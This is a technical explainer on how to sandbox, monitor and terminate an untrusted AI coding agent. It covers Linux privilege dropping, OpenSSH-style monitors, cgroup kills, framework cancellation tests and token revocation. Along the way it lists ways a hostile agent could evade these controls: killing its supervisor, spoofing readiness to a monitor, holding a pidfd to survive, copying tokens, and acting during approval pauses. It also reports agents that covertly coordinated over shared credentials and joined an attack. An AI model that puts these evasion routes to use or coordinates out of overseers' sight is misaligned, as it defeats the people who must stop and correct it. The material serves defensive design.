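Changing the user IDs clears only some of a process's capability sets. According to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, when the last of the three IDs stops being 0, the kernel clears the capabilities that the process can use now (the effective set), those it may switch on (permitted), and those that ordinary programs would keep (ambient). It leaves the inheritable and bounding sets alone. If the launcher has set the SECBIT_KEEP_CAPS flag, the process keeps its permitted set through the change, and the launcher must clear that set itself.

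The leftover sets matter when the process starts a program, because the kernel then computes a new permitted set:

new permitted = (inheritable ∩ file's inheritable) ∪ (file's permitted ∩ bounding) ∪ ambient

Program files can carry capabilities, which supply the two "file's" terms. They can also carry a setuid mark, which makes the program run with the ID of the file's owner. For example, the password-changing program *passwd* belongs to root and runs as root whoever starts it. For a program like this, the kernel normally treats both of the file's sets as full, so the result is everything in the inheritable and bounding sets. An agent with no privileges could so start a program that has all of root's privileges, and a bug in that program might give the agent control of it.

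When no_new_privs is set, the kernel ignores setuid bits, and file capabilities add no privileges. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* says that any process may set the flag, its descendants inherit it, and nobody can unset it. An empty capability bounding set provides a second barrier in case the launcher fails to set the flag.

However, the flag blocks only privilege that a process would gain by starting a program. A process that still has root's privilege can change its user ID even with the flag set, so the flag is no substitute for clearing the IDs. The flag can also stop some Linux security modules from tightening a process's restrictions when it starts a particular program.

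### Why these calls are error-prone

In *Setuid Demystified* (2002), Chen, Wagner and Dean examined the system calls that change user IDs on Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD. Reading the kernels' code proved slow and unreliable, so they built a model by experiment. A program running as root put a process into each combination of IDs, made each call, and recorded the result. Three 32-bit IDs have 2^96 combinations, but the kernels only compare IDs with each other and with 0, so a few values can stand for all of them. With root and one ordinary user, there are eight combinations.

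The model exposed mistakes in the Linux and FreeBSD manual pages and a bug in Linux. A certain sequence of calls removed root from the three usual IDs but left it in a fourth, which Linux uses for file access.

The *setuid* call caused the most trouble. On Linux and Solaris, it sets the real, effective and saved user IDs if the effective ID is 0, but otherwise sets only the effective ID. On FreeBSD, it always sets all three. So if a program lowers its privilege temporarily and later calls *setuid* to make the drop permanent, this works on FreeBSD but not on Linux, where the call still reports success.

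Version 8.10.1 of the mail program sendmail ran as root and called setuid to become an ordinary user before it did anything risky. A bug in Linux let an attacker start sendmail with an effective user ID of 0 but without the capability that setuid relies on. The call then changed only the effective user ID, so anyone who took over sendmail could get root back from the saved user ID.

In version 8.12.0, sendmail's developers stopped giving the program root privileges and gave it a special mail group instead. Sendmail dropped that group with `setgid`, which changes all three group IDs only when the caller is root. Removing root made sendmail safer, but it also broke the program's privilege disposal, because the mail group now stayed in the saved group ID. A launcher that changes its user IDs before its group IDs makes the same mistake.

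Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner revised this work in 2008 in *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity*. When they looked for a new example of the problem in current software, the first program they examined, the mail server Exim, had the flaw. Their procedure also covers the supplementary groups, which the earlier paper had left out. It sets those first, then the group IDs, then the user IDs, and finally reads everything back to compare it with the intended identity. The supplementary groups have to come before the group IDs because FreeBSD stores the effective group as the first entry in the supplementary list, so changing the list can overwrite the effective group.

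If a step fails, Tsafrir and colleagues advise the program to abort instead of returning an error, because its identity may be only partly changed. They also warn that their code is unsafe if other threads are running and doesn't handle capabilities. Ana's launcher should therefore run this code while it has only one thread, and handle the capability sets separately.

### Testing that the privilege has gone

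*setuid* can report success after changing only some of a process's user IDs, so its return code is weak evidence that the process has given up privilege. Chen, Wagner and Dean recommend *setresuid*, which names all three IDs and changes either all of them or none. They also recommend reading the IDs back, then trying to regain root and treating success as an error.

That last test is easy to get backwards. An old revision of a secure-coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) correctly says that privilege remains if the attempt to regain root succeeds, but its sample code goes to the error handler when the attempt fails. A program copied from it would treat every successful disposal as an error and continue after a failed one.

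Ana's child process should try to become user 0 (root) and user 1000 (Ana), because an agent that can become Ana has all 120 of her rights. It should also try to rejoin the launcher's old groups, read its capability sets from /proc, and compare its open files with the list of permitted handles.

Privilege disposal has to fail closed like the rest of the launch. In June 2026, the launcher in OpenShell, the NVIDIA software that runs NemoClaw's sandboxes, was leaving the capability bounding set untouched. The developer alangou (2026) proposed a fix in *fix(supervisor): drop sandbox child capability bounding set*, but a reviewer pointed out that the first version reported success even when the process lacked the capability to shrink the set, as happened under Podman. The new automated test would have missed this because it skipped itself in the same situation.

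NemoClaw's start-up script has deliberately allowed a similar downgrade. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening*, the script logs a warning and continues if it can't reduce the bounding set, unless the operator sets an option that makes the failure fatal. A full bounding set gives the agent little when no_new_privs is set and the inheritable set is empty, but the session then has only one of the two barriers its designer intended.

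### Becoming the agent or leaving a monitor behind

In the simplest design, the launcher's child process gives up its privileges and replaces its own program with the harness, and the launcher exits. No privileged process belonging only to this session remains, so nothing in the session can perform a privileged operation, even a reasonable one such as starting a sub-agent under a separate user ID.

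The other design keeps a monitor, a small privileged process that performs a fixed list of operations for the unprivileged one. OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a machine over a network, is the classic example. Its server used to handle each connection in a process that ran as root until the user logged out. The process needed root to check passwords, create terminals, and sign with the machine's private key, which proves to users that they have reached the right machine. The same process parsed and decompressed whatever strangers sent it, so a bug in any of that code could give a stranger root access.

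Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split it in two. A login now works as follows:

1. The monitor keeps root and creates a child. The child makes an empty directory its whole file tree, switches to an otherwise unused user ID, and only then starts to read from the network.
2. The child negotiates encryption with the user's machine. To prove the server's identity, it sends the monitor a hash of the values that the two sides exchanged, and the monitor returns a signature. The private key never enters the child's memory.
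3. The child passes on the user name. The monitor checks whether that user may log in and remembers the name.
4. The child passes on the password, or a signature made with the user's own key. The monitor checks it and decides whether the login has succeeded.
5. A new child replaces the old one and runs under the user's ID.
6. The new child can ask the monitor for a terminal. The monitor opens one and passes the open handle back. It also signs again when the two sides renew their encryption keys.

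The monitor keeps a table of the requests it will accept, and the table changes as the login proceeds. At first the child may ask only for encryption parameters and a signature, once each. It may then only submit a user name, and after that only attempt to authenticate. A different table applies after login. If the child makes a request that the current table doesn't allow, the monitor exits. An attacker who has taken over the child can therefore try very few requests at any one time.

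The monitor has to replace the child after login because only root can switch to another user's ID. The old child packs its encryption keys, message counters and unread data, sends them to the monitor and exits. The monitor creates a new process, which switches to the user's ID and unpacks the data. The monitor never unpacks the data, so a corrupted package can harm only the new child.

Compression made this harder because the compression library's internal state was difficult to pack, so Provos and colleagues kept that state in memory shared with the monitor. According to MIT's lecture notes *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*, this code was complex and had bugs. OpenSSH's developers removed it in 2016, when they stopped compressing data before login. The rest of the basic design is still in use.

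### What the split achieved

Provos and colleagues counted the lines of code that run on each side, including the outside libraries that OpenSSH uses. The unprivileged side had 17,589 lines (67.7%) and the privileged side had 8,391 (32.3%). The monitor itself was 900 of the privileged lines. Most of the rest was cryptography and authentication code that the monitor calls, so a reviewer who read only the monitor would miss about nine-tenths of the code that runs as root. Splitting OpenSSH meant changing about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000.

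Any slowdown was smaller than the variation between runs. On a 1.13 GHz laptop, a login without compression took 0.774 seconds, compared with 0.767 before, and sending 10 megabytes took 1.994 seconds, compared with 1.989. Bulk data never passes through the monitor, which handles only a few short requests per login.

They then went through five known bugs, each of which could make an attacker root in the old design:

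| Bug | When an attacker could use it | What the attacker gets after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in a check on network packets | Before login | A process with no privilege and an empty file tree |
| Memory error in the zlib compression library | Before login | The same |
| Error in challenge-response login | Before login | The same |
| Off-by-one error in the code for channels | After login | The user's own account |
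| Error in passing on Kerberos login tickets | After login | The user's own account |

These results come from working out which process runs the faulty code, not from staged attacks. Still, some of the bugs were discovered only after Provos and colleagues had built the split, so they can't have designed it around those bugs. The zlib bug is especially relevant to a launcher because reviewing OpenSSH's own code, however carefully, would not have found it.

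Assuming that bugs are spread evenly through the code, they estimate from the line counts that two-thirds of future bugs will not give an attacker extra privilege. The benefit may be larger, because the unprivileged side handles arbitrary data from strangers while the monitor reads short requests in a fixed format.

A stranger who controls the child can still use the network, exhaust the machine's memory, or ask the monitor for a signature. As the MIT notes point out, the stranger could use that signature to impersonate the server to someone else, but only for one connection, because each new connection needs a new signature. If the child held the key, the stranger could keep impersonating the server from anywhere.

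### A monitor for an agent

Ana's session could use the same design, with a monitor that signs the agent's requests to the code-hosting service or starts sub-agents with narrower rights than their parent. *Privtrans* (Brumley and Song, 2004) splits C programs automatically, and its monitor can run on a different machine. If Ana's monitor did so, a kernel bug on her machine would not expose the signing key.

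OpenSSH's table of requests is harder to copy. OpenSSH's monitor checks the password itself, so it can detect when a login has succeeded. A monitor for Ana's agent has no comparable way to detect when the agent has finished reading code and is ready to publish a fix. If the agent could advance the table by reporting that it was ready, the table would provide no protection. The monitor can safely use facts it establishes itself, such as the time, the number of requests so far, or Ana's approval through a separate channel.

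Replacing the process also carries over only partly to agents. In OpenSSH, corrupted state from the old child reaches a process with the rights of a user who has just logged in and could use those rights anyway. An agent's state includes its transcript, so if a monitor replaced Ana's agent with one that may also write to shared-lib and handed over the transcript, any injected instructions in it would reach an agent with more authority. The new agent should start from Ana's request instead.

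For a 30-minute fix to one repository, the launcher that becomes the agent seems the better choice. The termination, revocation and audit services are needed either way, and a monitor would add one more privileged process for the agent to attack.

### Does the launcher leave the TCB?

A tempting argument holds that the launcher stops being part of the TCB once it has dropped its privilege:

1. The launcher has permanently given up its privilege.
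2. A process without privilege cannot break the session's restrictions.
3. A component that cannot break the restrictions is not in the TCB.

The disposal steps and tests are meant to make the first premise true. The second premise also holds for anything the launcher does *after* disposal, provided that "privilege" includes all authority beyond the agent's own and that nothing still relies on the launcher to act.

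The argument fails at the third premise, which leaves out what the launcher has already done. A mistake can take effect long after it is made. If the launcher mounted Ana's home directory by mistake at 10:00, the agent can read her keys at 10:12, when the launcher can no longer correct the mistake. The whole session depends on the launcher's work, so the launcher stays in the TCB for all 30 minutes.

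Disposal makes the launcher much harder to attack. The launcher finishes processing Ana's request, some configuration files and the replies of a few services before the agent's first instruction runs. A reviewer has to check how it behaves on those inputs. A monitor needs the same review and must also withstand half an hour of requests from a hostile agent. The launcher's files also need protection between sessions, because an agent that could rewrite them would control the next launch.

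A second program could check the launcher's work. In OpenShell, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a supervisor outside the sandbox has to confirm the boundary before the agent starts. Launcher errors that the supervisor catches can't harm the session, but the supervisor is then part of the TCB, and the launcher remains part of it for everything the supervisor doesn't check.

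### A supervisor with the agent's user ID

Suppose the launcher drops to user ID 1500 and stays alive to stop the session at 10:30. It no longer has special privileges, but the time limit depends on it, and the agent runs under the same user ID. Linux lets a process send a kill signal to any process that has the same user ID and that it can address by process ID. The agent could therefore kill the launcher at 10:05 and keep running with no time limit.

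OpenSSH has a related problem, because the children that serve different connections before login share one ID. Provos and colleagues relied on the operating system to mark any process that has switched away from root, so that only root may signal or inspect it. The equivalent mark on Linux would not protect Ana's supervisor, because it prevents inspection but not kill signals, and it normally disappears when the process starts a new program.

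In OpenShell, the agent also inherits the user ID of the runtime that starts it. To compensate, NVIDIA blocks the system calls that inspect another process or read its memory, and leaves network access decisions to an outside supervisor. Ana's supervisor could likewise run outside the session's PID namespace, where the agent can't refer to it by PID. Running the two under different user IDs is simpler and doesn't depend on listing every dangerous call.

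### A launcher that keeps one privileged socket

Suppose the launcher clears every ID and capability but leaves its connection to the token issuer open. It can't become root again, so it passes the tests on its IDs, but it can still request a token for any of the company's repositories over that connection.

The kernel mostly checks a process's rights when it opens a file or connects a socket, and seldom checks them again on use. A service on the same machine that looks up the caller's ID through the kernel may still see root after the process drops privileges, because Linux records that ID when the connection is made. The no_new_privs flag doesn't help either, because using an open socket requires no new privilege. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the flag also doesn't stop a suitably privileged process from receiving open files over a socket.

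If the harness inherits this socket, the agent effectively holds the company's most powerful credential. If only the launcher keeps it, the launcher becomes a monitor with no list of permitted requests. Either way, the argument's first premise is false, even though all three user IDs are 1500.

Brumley and Song dealt with a similar case, a program that needs a kind of network socket that only root can create. Their monitor creates the socket, keeps it, and gives the child a number that stands for it. The child sends that number with each request, and the monitor decides whether to carry the request out. As they point out, a monitor that handed over the socket could no longer enforce any policy on its use. OpenSSH hands over the terminal, which is reasonable because users may do anything with their own terminals. The issuer's socket is too powerful for that, so the launcher should close it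 or leave it with a monitor that checks every request.

### A launcher that never had privilege

A launcher that never runs as root is still part of the TCB, because it sets the agent's limits. Sandlock never runs as root, and OpenShell's sandbox runtime now refuses to start unless it has an ordinary user ID, no capabilities, and no_new_privs already set. If either one wrongly gives the agent access to a directory, the agent can read that directory.

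"Unprivileged" is also relative. A launcher that Ana runs under her own ID can read her login keys and use all 120 of her rights, whereas the agent has only 2. The launcher can clear the environment, close files and switch keyrings, but the agent keeps Ana's ID, so the kernel's ordinary permission checks don't protect her files from it.

In exchange, a bug in the rootless launcher can compromise Ana's account but not the whole machine. This helps a lot on a server with many users but only a little on her own laptop, because nearly everything worth stealing there is in her account.

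OpenShell doesn't need a root launcher to give the agent a separate ID, because Docker, Podman or a similar system chooses the ID before the runtime starts. In Docker's usual setup, one of Docker's own root processes still performs the privileged step. Docker is far larger than the launcher it replaces and stays privileged while the agent runs.

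## Ending a session

In minute 12, Ana changes her mind and wants the agent stopped. She can't rely on the launcher, which by now has either exited or given up root. Without root, the launcher can't signal an agent that has a different user ID, and if they share an ID, the agent can kill the launcher first.

Termination therefore needs a service that has kept its privilege. The service needs authority to signal the session's processes and a correct record of what belongs to the session, including work on other machines. Ana's order must also reach the service through a channel that the agent can't block. If she types "stop" in the harness's own window, the order goes to the harness, which may be busy, broken or hostile. A separate command that contacts the service directly avoids this, provided the agent can't disable the service by filling the disk or using up memory.

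### Stopping processes on one machine

The usual way to stop a program on Linux is to send it a signal, a numbered message that the kernel delivers to a process. SIGTERM is a request to exit, which the process may ignore. SIGKILL ends the process before it runs any more of its own code. Killing the harness normally doesn't end the programs it started. The kernel gives them a new parent and they keep running.

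A signal can also go to a process group. When Ana presses Ctrl-C in a terminal, for example, every process in the foreground group gets a signal. But shells routinely start background jobs in their own groups, and a program can move itself to a new group, so an untrusted agent could leave its group at any time.

The control group, or cgroup, is a better record of what belongs to a session. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes it as a mechanism for organising processes in a hierarchy. A new process starts in its parent's cgroup and can't leave without write access to the files that control membership. If the launcher creates the waiting child in a fresh cgroup and withholds that access, all the child's descendants stay in that cgroup.

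To end the session, the termination service writes "1" to the cgroup.kill file of the session's cgroup. According to Brauner (2021), the kernel then sends SIGKILL to every process in that cgroup and its descendants. A service that instead read the list of processes and killed them one at a time might never finish if a program kept creating new ones. Brauner explains that with cgroup.kill, the kernel first sets a flag on the cgroup, checks it each time a process creates a child, and kills any child created during the operation before that child can run.

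After a successful write, the service has to wait until the kernel reports that the cgroup is empty, because a process waiting on a faulty disk can take a while to die.

Ana's session also has its own PID namespace, and the kernel ends every process in such a namespace when the first one dies. According to the Linux kernel's *cgroup* commit, one SIGKILL sent to the first process from outside therefore kills the whole container. But if the first process has already died, Linux may have reused its ID. For example, if the first process had ID 4120 and crashed at 10:05, Linux may have given 4120 to Ana's text editor by 10:12. A service running as root that then sent SIGKILL to 4120 would kill the editor.

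Linux man-pages' *pidfd_send_signal(2)* describes the remedy for reused process IDs, which is to signal the process through a pidfd. A pidfd is a file descriptor that refers to one particular process. If that process has ended, the signal fails, even if another process now has the same ID. The launcher should obtain the pidfd in the same call that creates the child and pass it to the termination service at Commit. If the service opened a pidfd later from a stored ID, that ID could already belong to another process. Holding a pidfd does not grant permission to kill the process, so the service still needs its privilege.

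If the termination service crashes, nothing ends the session at 10:30. Linux can send a child a signal when its parent dies, but Brauner notes that the kernel cancels this signal when the child's credentials cross a privilege boundary, as they do when the child gives up root. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH v4 2/4] pidfd*, proposes a flag for sandboxes that would make the kernel kill the child when the last copy of the pidfd from its creation closes. A crash of the service would then end the session, so the time limit would fail closed. The launcher would have to keep copies of the pidfd out of the session, because an agent that held one could keep itself alive.

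### Cancelling, stopping and proving that nothing follows

An agent's requests can take effect after its process has ended. Suppose the agent sends a change to the code-hosting service, and the termination service kills the session a tenth of a second later. The request is already on the network, so the change reaches billing after the session has ended.

A request to cancel gives a well-behaved agent time to save its work and finish, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. A forced stop ends the processes even if they don't respond to that request, and on Ana's machine an empty cgroup is good evidence that it worked. Proof of no further effect must also establish that nothing the session has sent, queued or delegated can still change anything.

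That proof has to come from the places where effects happen, such as the hosting service, or from a component that every request to them must pass through, because no list of processes can provide it.

### What six agent frameworks do after a stop

Many harnesses are built on agent frameworks, which are libraries with ready-made controls for pausing a run for approval, cancelling it or giving it a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether those controls do what an operator would expect. The paper, published in July, states the expectation as four safety clauses about the effects that the operator means to control:

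- *Approval.* No such effect happens between the pause and the decision.
- *Rejection.* A rejected effect never happens.
- *Resumption.* Each effect happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- *Cancellation and timeout.* Once the caller has seen the run stop, no further effect of that run happens.

An effect counts as having occurred once the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it hands over an email for delivery. Khan wrote small test programs around each control, with no language model involved, and logged exactly when the effect occurred.

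| Framework | Effect during an approval pause | Effect repeated after resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before the action | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the effect |
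| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failure during approval occurs because these frameworks can run several branches of a task in parallel, and a pause suspends only the branch that triggered it. A refund on another branch goes out while approval is still pending. Deciding quickly doesn't help, because that branch finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject the refund.

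To test how general this leak was, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. All 577 effects that were parallel to the pause and in the same step happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

Whether cancelling a run stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote the tool. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool written as a coroutine (code that regularly hands control back to the framework) stopped cleanly. The same logic on a separate thread ran to completion, even after the caller had been told that the run was cancelled. An operator can't tell from the cancel button which way a tool was written. The OpenAI framework handles timeouts better, because it rejects a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt.

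Khan then ran LangGraph with real models, using three tasks chosen to provoke the problem and 300 runs for each model. Effects occurred during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. The framework carried out the consequential action during the pause whenever a model issued it alongside another call, so the differences between models reflect only how often each one did so.

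The combination seems to be rarer in ordinary work. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that Khan didn't write, the models never issued a consequential action together with a harmless lookup in 71 opportunities, though GPT-4o sometimes issued two consequential actions at once. Khan also collected 13 public bug reports of related failures, and none describes an effect that took place while someone was deciding. Newer models may behave differently. An attacker can ask for the combination, so its rarity in ordinary work offers little protection. Given an injected instruction to issue a refund, the models produced the combination in 121 of 400 runs, and the refund went out during the pause in all 121.

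### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that a tool must consult before it acts. The tool submits the name of the run, a key that identifies the effect, and whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then works through these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
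3. If someone has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, record it as released and let it proceed.

The first rule is a fence, a gate that checks each action just before it takes effect and rejects any authorised before a given cut-off. A thread that survives cancellation can keep computing, but the gate blocks its next action. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action took effect during a pause. In a separate test on 20 τ-bench episodes, the gate let through all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

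Khan used four tools to check the gate's decision rules. The first proved the safety properties for a model of the rules that handles one request at a time. The second explored every ordering of simultaneous requests for a small number of runs and effects, up to 74.8 million states, and the third extended the result to any number. The fourth tested the Rust code under every interleaving of two threads. Khan also ran the same 12 million random operations on the model and the code, and their results never differed. This testing is strong, but it doesn't prove that the code matches the model. The compiler, the standard library and the operating system also remain trusted.

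The effort found two real bugs. In one, a tool could resubmit an effect that was waiting for approval, mark it as not needing approval, and have it released. A later approval would release it again.

The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the gate, and the first criterion for a reference monitor is that every effect does. In the simplest installation, a developer wraps each tool in about 20 lines of code, and any tool the developer forgets to wrap silently bypasses the gate. Khan also built a stricter version in which the kernel blocks every network connection except the one to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error. Shared files and other local channels need separate rules, for which Khan used seccomp and Landlock.

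Ana's session has only one network route, through the proxy, so the proxy is the natural place for these checks. The proxy should also send the approved request itself. SoundGate is designed for honest tools that ask for a release and then act on it. An untrusted harness that could send requests itself might obtain a release at 10:11 and use it at 10:13, after Ana had cancelled.

Even then, a request that the proxy has already sent cannot be recalled. To satisfy the fourth clause literally, the termination service must determine the outcome of every such request before it reports that the session has stopped.

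### What operators can use now

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared the controls in seven frameworks and protocols, using their documentation and released software. A2A is a protocol for communication between agents, and MCP is a protocol for connecting agents to tools.

| Framework or protocol | What an operator can stop | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | One task at a time | The agent attempts to cancel, with no guarantee of success |
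| LangGraph | One run or many | The worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
| AutoGen | A run or the whole runtime | Code executors die; ordinary tools finish |
| CrewAI | Nothing directly; time and iteration limits only | Human review follows the action |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run, now or after the current turn | Interruptible tools stop; others continue |
| MCP | A request or a task | The receiver may ignore the cancellation |
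| Semantic Kernel | An orchestration (experimental) or the runtime | Agents that already have their messages continue |

Nearly all of these are requests to cancel. A stop is forced only when something kills the process, as AutoGen does with its code executors. None of the seven identifies which other agents have already used a faulty agent's output.

This omission matters when agents work together. In tests with A2A, cancelling the faulty agent prevented all later harmful effects in only 12 of 42 runs, because other agents had already read its output and acted on it. Cancelling everything prevented them in all 42 runs but kept none of the healthy work that was at risk. Airlock, proposed by Zhan and colleagues, records which agent has read what and stops only the affected work. It also succeeded in all 42 runs and kept a median of 83% or 100% of the healthy work, depending on the setting.

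Airlock needs a trusted process on every machine and a central coordinator that collects their records. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents, the coordinator fell up to two minutes behind. It confirmed containment in none of 22 runs, and harmful effects got through in 21. But it labelled those cases "indeterminate" and never falsely reported success. Ana's termination service also needs an "indeterminate" result, in addition to success and failure, for when a record is missing or a machine doesn't respond.

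Stopping every running agent may not be enough if new ones start under the same conditions. Zhan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents meant to work separately used shared credentials to turn a package repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

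### Stopping Ana's agent

Suppose that at 10:12 the agent has a test running in the background, a build waiting in a queue at the hosting service, and a sub-agent at work on another machine. The termination service could proceed as follows:

1. It fences session 71 at the proxy, so that no new request goes out, and stops the launcher from starting anything more for that session.
2. It sends SIGTERM and allows the harness a few seconds to save its notes.
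3. It writes to cgroup.kill and waits for the cgroup to become empty.
4. It cancels the work on other machines.
5. It checks the outcome of every outstanding request and reports either that the session has ended or what remains unknown.

The fence comes before the few seconds' notice because a hostile agent could otherwise use that time to send something. Once the fence is in place, the agent can do only local work.

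Step 3 kills the background test, even if it has moved to another process group. But if the tests use Docker, killing the cgroup may miss their containers. Docker's own service creates each container, so the container isn't descended from the session and normally sits in a different cgroup. The component that passes the agent's requests to Docker has to label each container with the session's number, because the agent could leave the label off if it were responsible for adding it. The termination service can then find the containers and kill them too.

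Nothing on Ana's machine can kill the queued build. The termination service has to find it and needs its own permission to cancel it. If the agent acts under its own identity, the service can list every build that identity has started since 10:00. If the agent acts as Ana, the list also includes builds she started herself, and the service might cancel one of those. The cancellation is again only a request, and the build may start before it arrives, so the termination service has to keep checking until the hosting service reports a final state. If the build has already deployed the change, stopping it won't undo the deployment.

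The sub-agent needs a termination service on its own machine. In Airlock's main tests, the slowest 1% of stop commands to the busiest site took at least about 2.3 seconds to confirm, which is long enough for the sub-agent to cause another effect. If the connection is down, Ana's service receives no confirmation and can't determine whether the sub-agent is still running.

A lease limits that uncertainty. The remote service lets the sub-agent run for 60 seconds at a time and kills it unless Ana's service renews the lease. Once Ana's service stops renewing, it can conclude that the sub-agent has stopped after 60 seconds, plus a margin for differences between the clocks. That conclusion depends on the remote service working correctly, so the remote service is in the TCB for the time limit. However, any network failure of more than a minute also kills healthy work. Killing the sub-agent leaves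 any copy of its token usable until somebody revokes it.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, which checks that agents told to stop have lost their access and are doing nothing. It also recommends testing agents as a team, since tests of single agents miss what they can do together. A useful drill for Ana's company would include a background process, a queued build and a remote sub-agent, and would cut the network connection halfway through.

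### Who may stop a session

Some of the mechanisms above make it easy to give a program the power to stop others by mistake. Xie (2026), in *[PATCH] Documentation/cgroup-v2*, warns that cgroup.kill ignores the usual rules on who may signal whom. Anyone who can write to the file, or who receives an open handle to it, can kill everything in that cgroup. If the launcher gave Ana's agent the file for a cgroup that also contained her colleagues' sessions, the agent could end those sessions.

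Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, raised a similar objection to *[PATCH RFC v3 2/4] pidfd* (Brauner, 2026), an earlier version of the proposal to tie a child's life to a pidfd. A user can start certain programs that run with more privilege than the user has. Torvalds pointed out that this version would also let the user kill those programs, which the user would otherwise have no right to do.

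In Ana's company, either she or an administrator should be able to stop her session, and it should also stop when its time limit expires. An agent may end its own session but no other. The termination service has to authenticate each order, since a forged one would let an outsider interrupt any work in the company. Automatic monitors are harder to handle because, if a monitor stops any session that looks suspicious, an attacker can stop a session by placing suspicious text where the agent will read it.

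Pausing a session is often a better option for a monitor than killing it. Writing to another file, cgroup.freeze, suspends every process in a cgroup without destroying its state. Combined with the fence at the proxy, this gives a person time to decide whether to kill the session or let it continue. If the monitor was mistaken, Ana loses a few minutes instead of the whole session. However, freezing has the same delegation problem as killing, and it doesn't affect the queued build or the remote sub-agent.

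A wrongful stop order can do more harm the more sessions it ends. Ana loses little if someone wrongly ends her attempt to fix a test, but a company that relies on agents to restart its servers could suffer an outage if someone stopped them all. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises this risk and notes that when AI is part of a company's software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should control the switch. In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill of 23 July that was still a proposal in the autumn, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown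 of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

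## Revoking credentials and delegated authority

If Ana's agent has copied its token to another machine, the copy still works after the termination service has killed every process in the session. To disable the copy before it expires, somebody has to revoke the token. Unlike expiry, which needs only a clock, revocation requires a decision and a way to send it to every service that accepts the credential.

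Revoking a credential doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. If the agent made a bad change in billing at 10:09 and Ana revokes its token at 10:10, the change stays until she reverses it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five reasons to revoke besides a stop order: a finished task, a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of calls, a detected injection and a change to the agent's model or prompt. Its scheme has separate states for suspended and retired agents, so an administrator can block an agent while investigating an alarm and restore it if the alarm was false.

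### How long a revoked token keeps working

The simplest design gives tokens a short life and never revokes them. Suppose Ana's agent had a five-minute token that a trusted service kept renewing. The service could end the agent's access within five minutes by not renewing the token. But an outage during any renewal could interrupt a healthy session.

Many tokens are self-contained. The token lists the rights it grants and its expiry time, the issuer signs it, and the hosting service checks the signature without contacting anyone. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about web interfaces, points out that the signature proves only that the issuer once approved the token's contents, not that it still does. To revoke such a token, somebody has to give the service newer information than the token contains.

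*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request in which the client sends a token to the authorisation server, which invalidates it. A late draft edited by Lodderstedt says that this takes effect immediately, but that in practice the revocation may reach some servers later than others. The draft also says that when a client revokes a refresh token, which is exchanged for new access tokens, a server that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate those from the same grant. But if Ana revokes only the access token, whoever holds the refresh token may be able to get another.

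A companion standard, RFC 7662, defines introspection, in which the hosting service sends each token it receives to the authorisation server, which reports whether the token is still active. Services often cache the reply briefly so that they don't have to query the authorisation server every time an agent makes a request.

The exposure window is the longest time for which a revoked token can still start something new:

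exposure window = min(remaining lifetime, propagation delay + cache time)

Suppose Ana's token is valid from 10:00 to 10:30 and she revokes it at 10:10.

| How the token is checked | Exposure window | Last moment it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, signature only | 20 minutes | 10:30:00 |
| Introspection, with 5 seconds' propagation and a 60-second cache | 65 seconds | 10:11:05 |
| Credential broker that checks every request | The time the order takes to reach the broker | Just after 10:10:00 |

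The 65 seconds is a worst case, in which the hosting service gets the reply "active" just before 10:10:05 from a server that hasn't yet received the revocation, and relies on that reply for another minute. If Ana had revoked the token at 10:29:30, the window would have been 30 seconds, because the token would have expired first.

With a broker, the agent never holds the token. The broker removes session 71 from its list and refuses the session's next request. The token remains valid at the hosting service, so the revocation service should cancel it there too, in case someone has obtained a copy from the broker.

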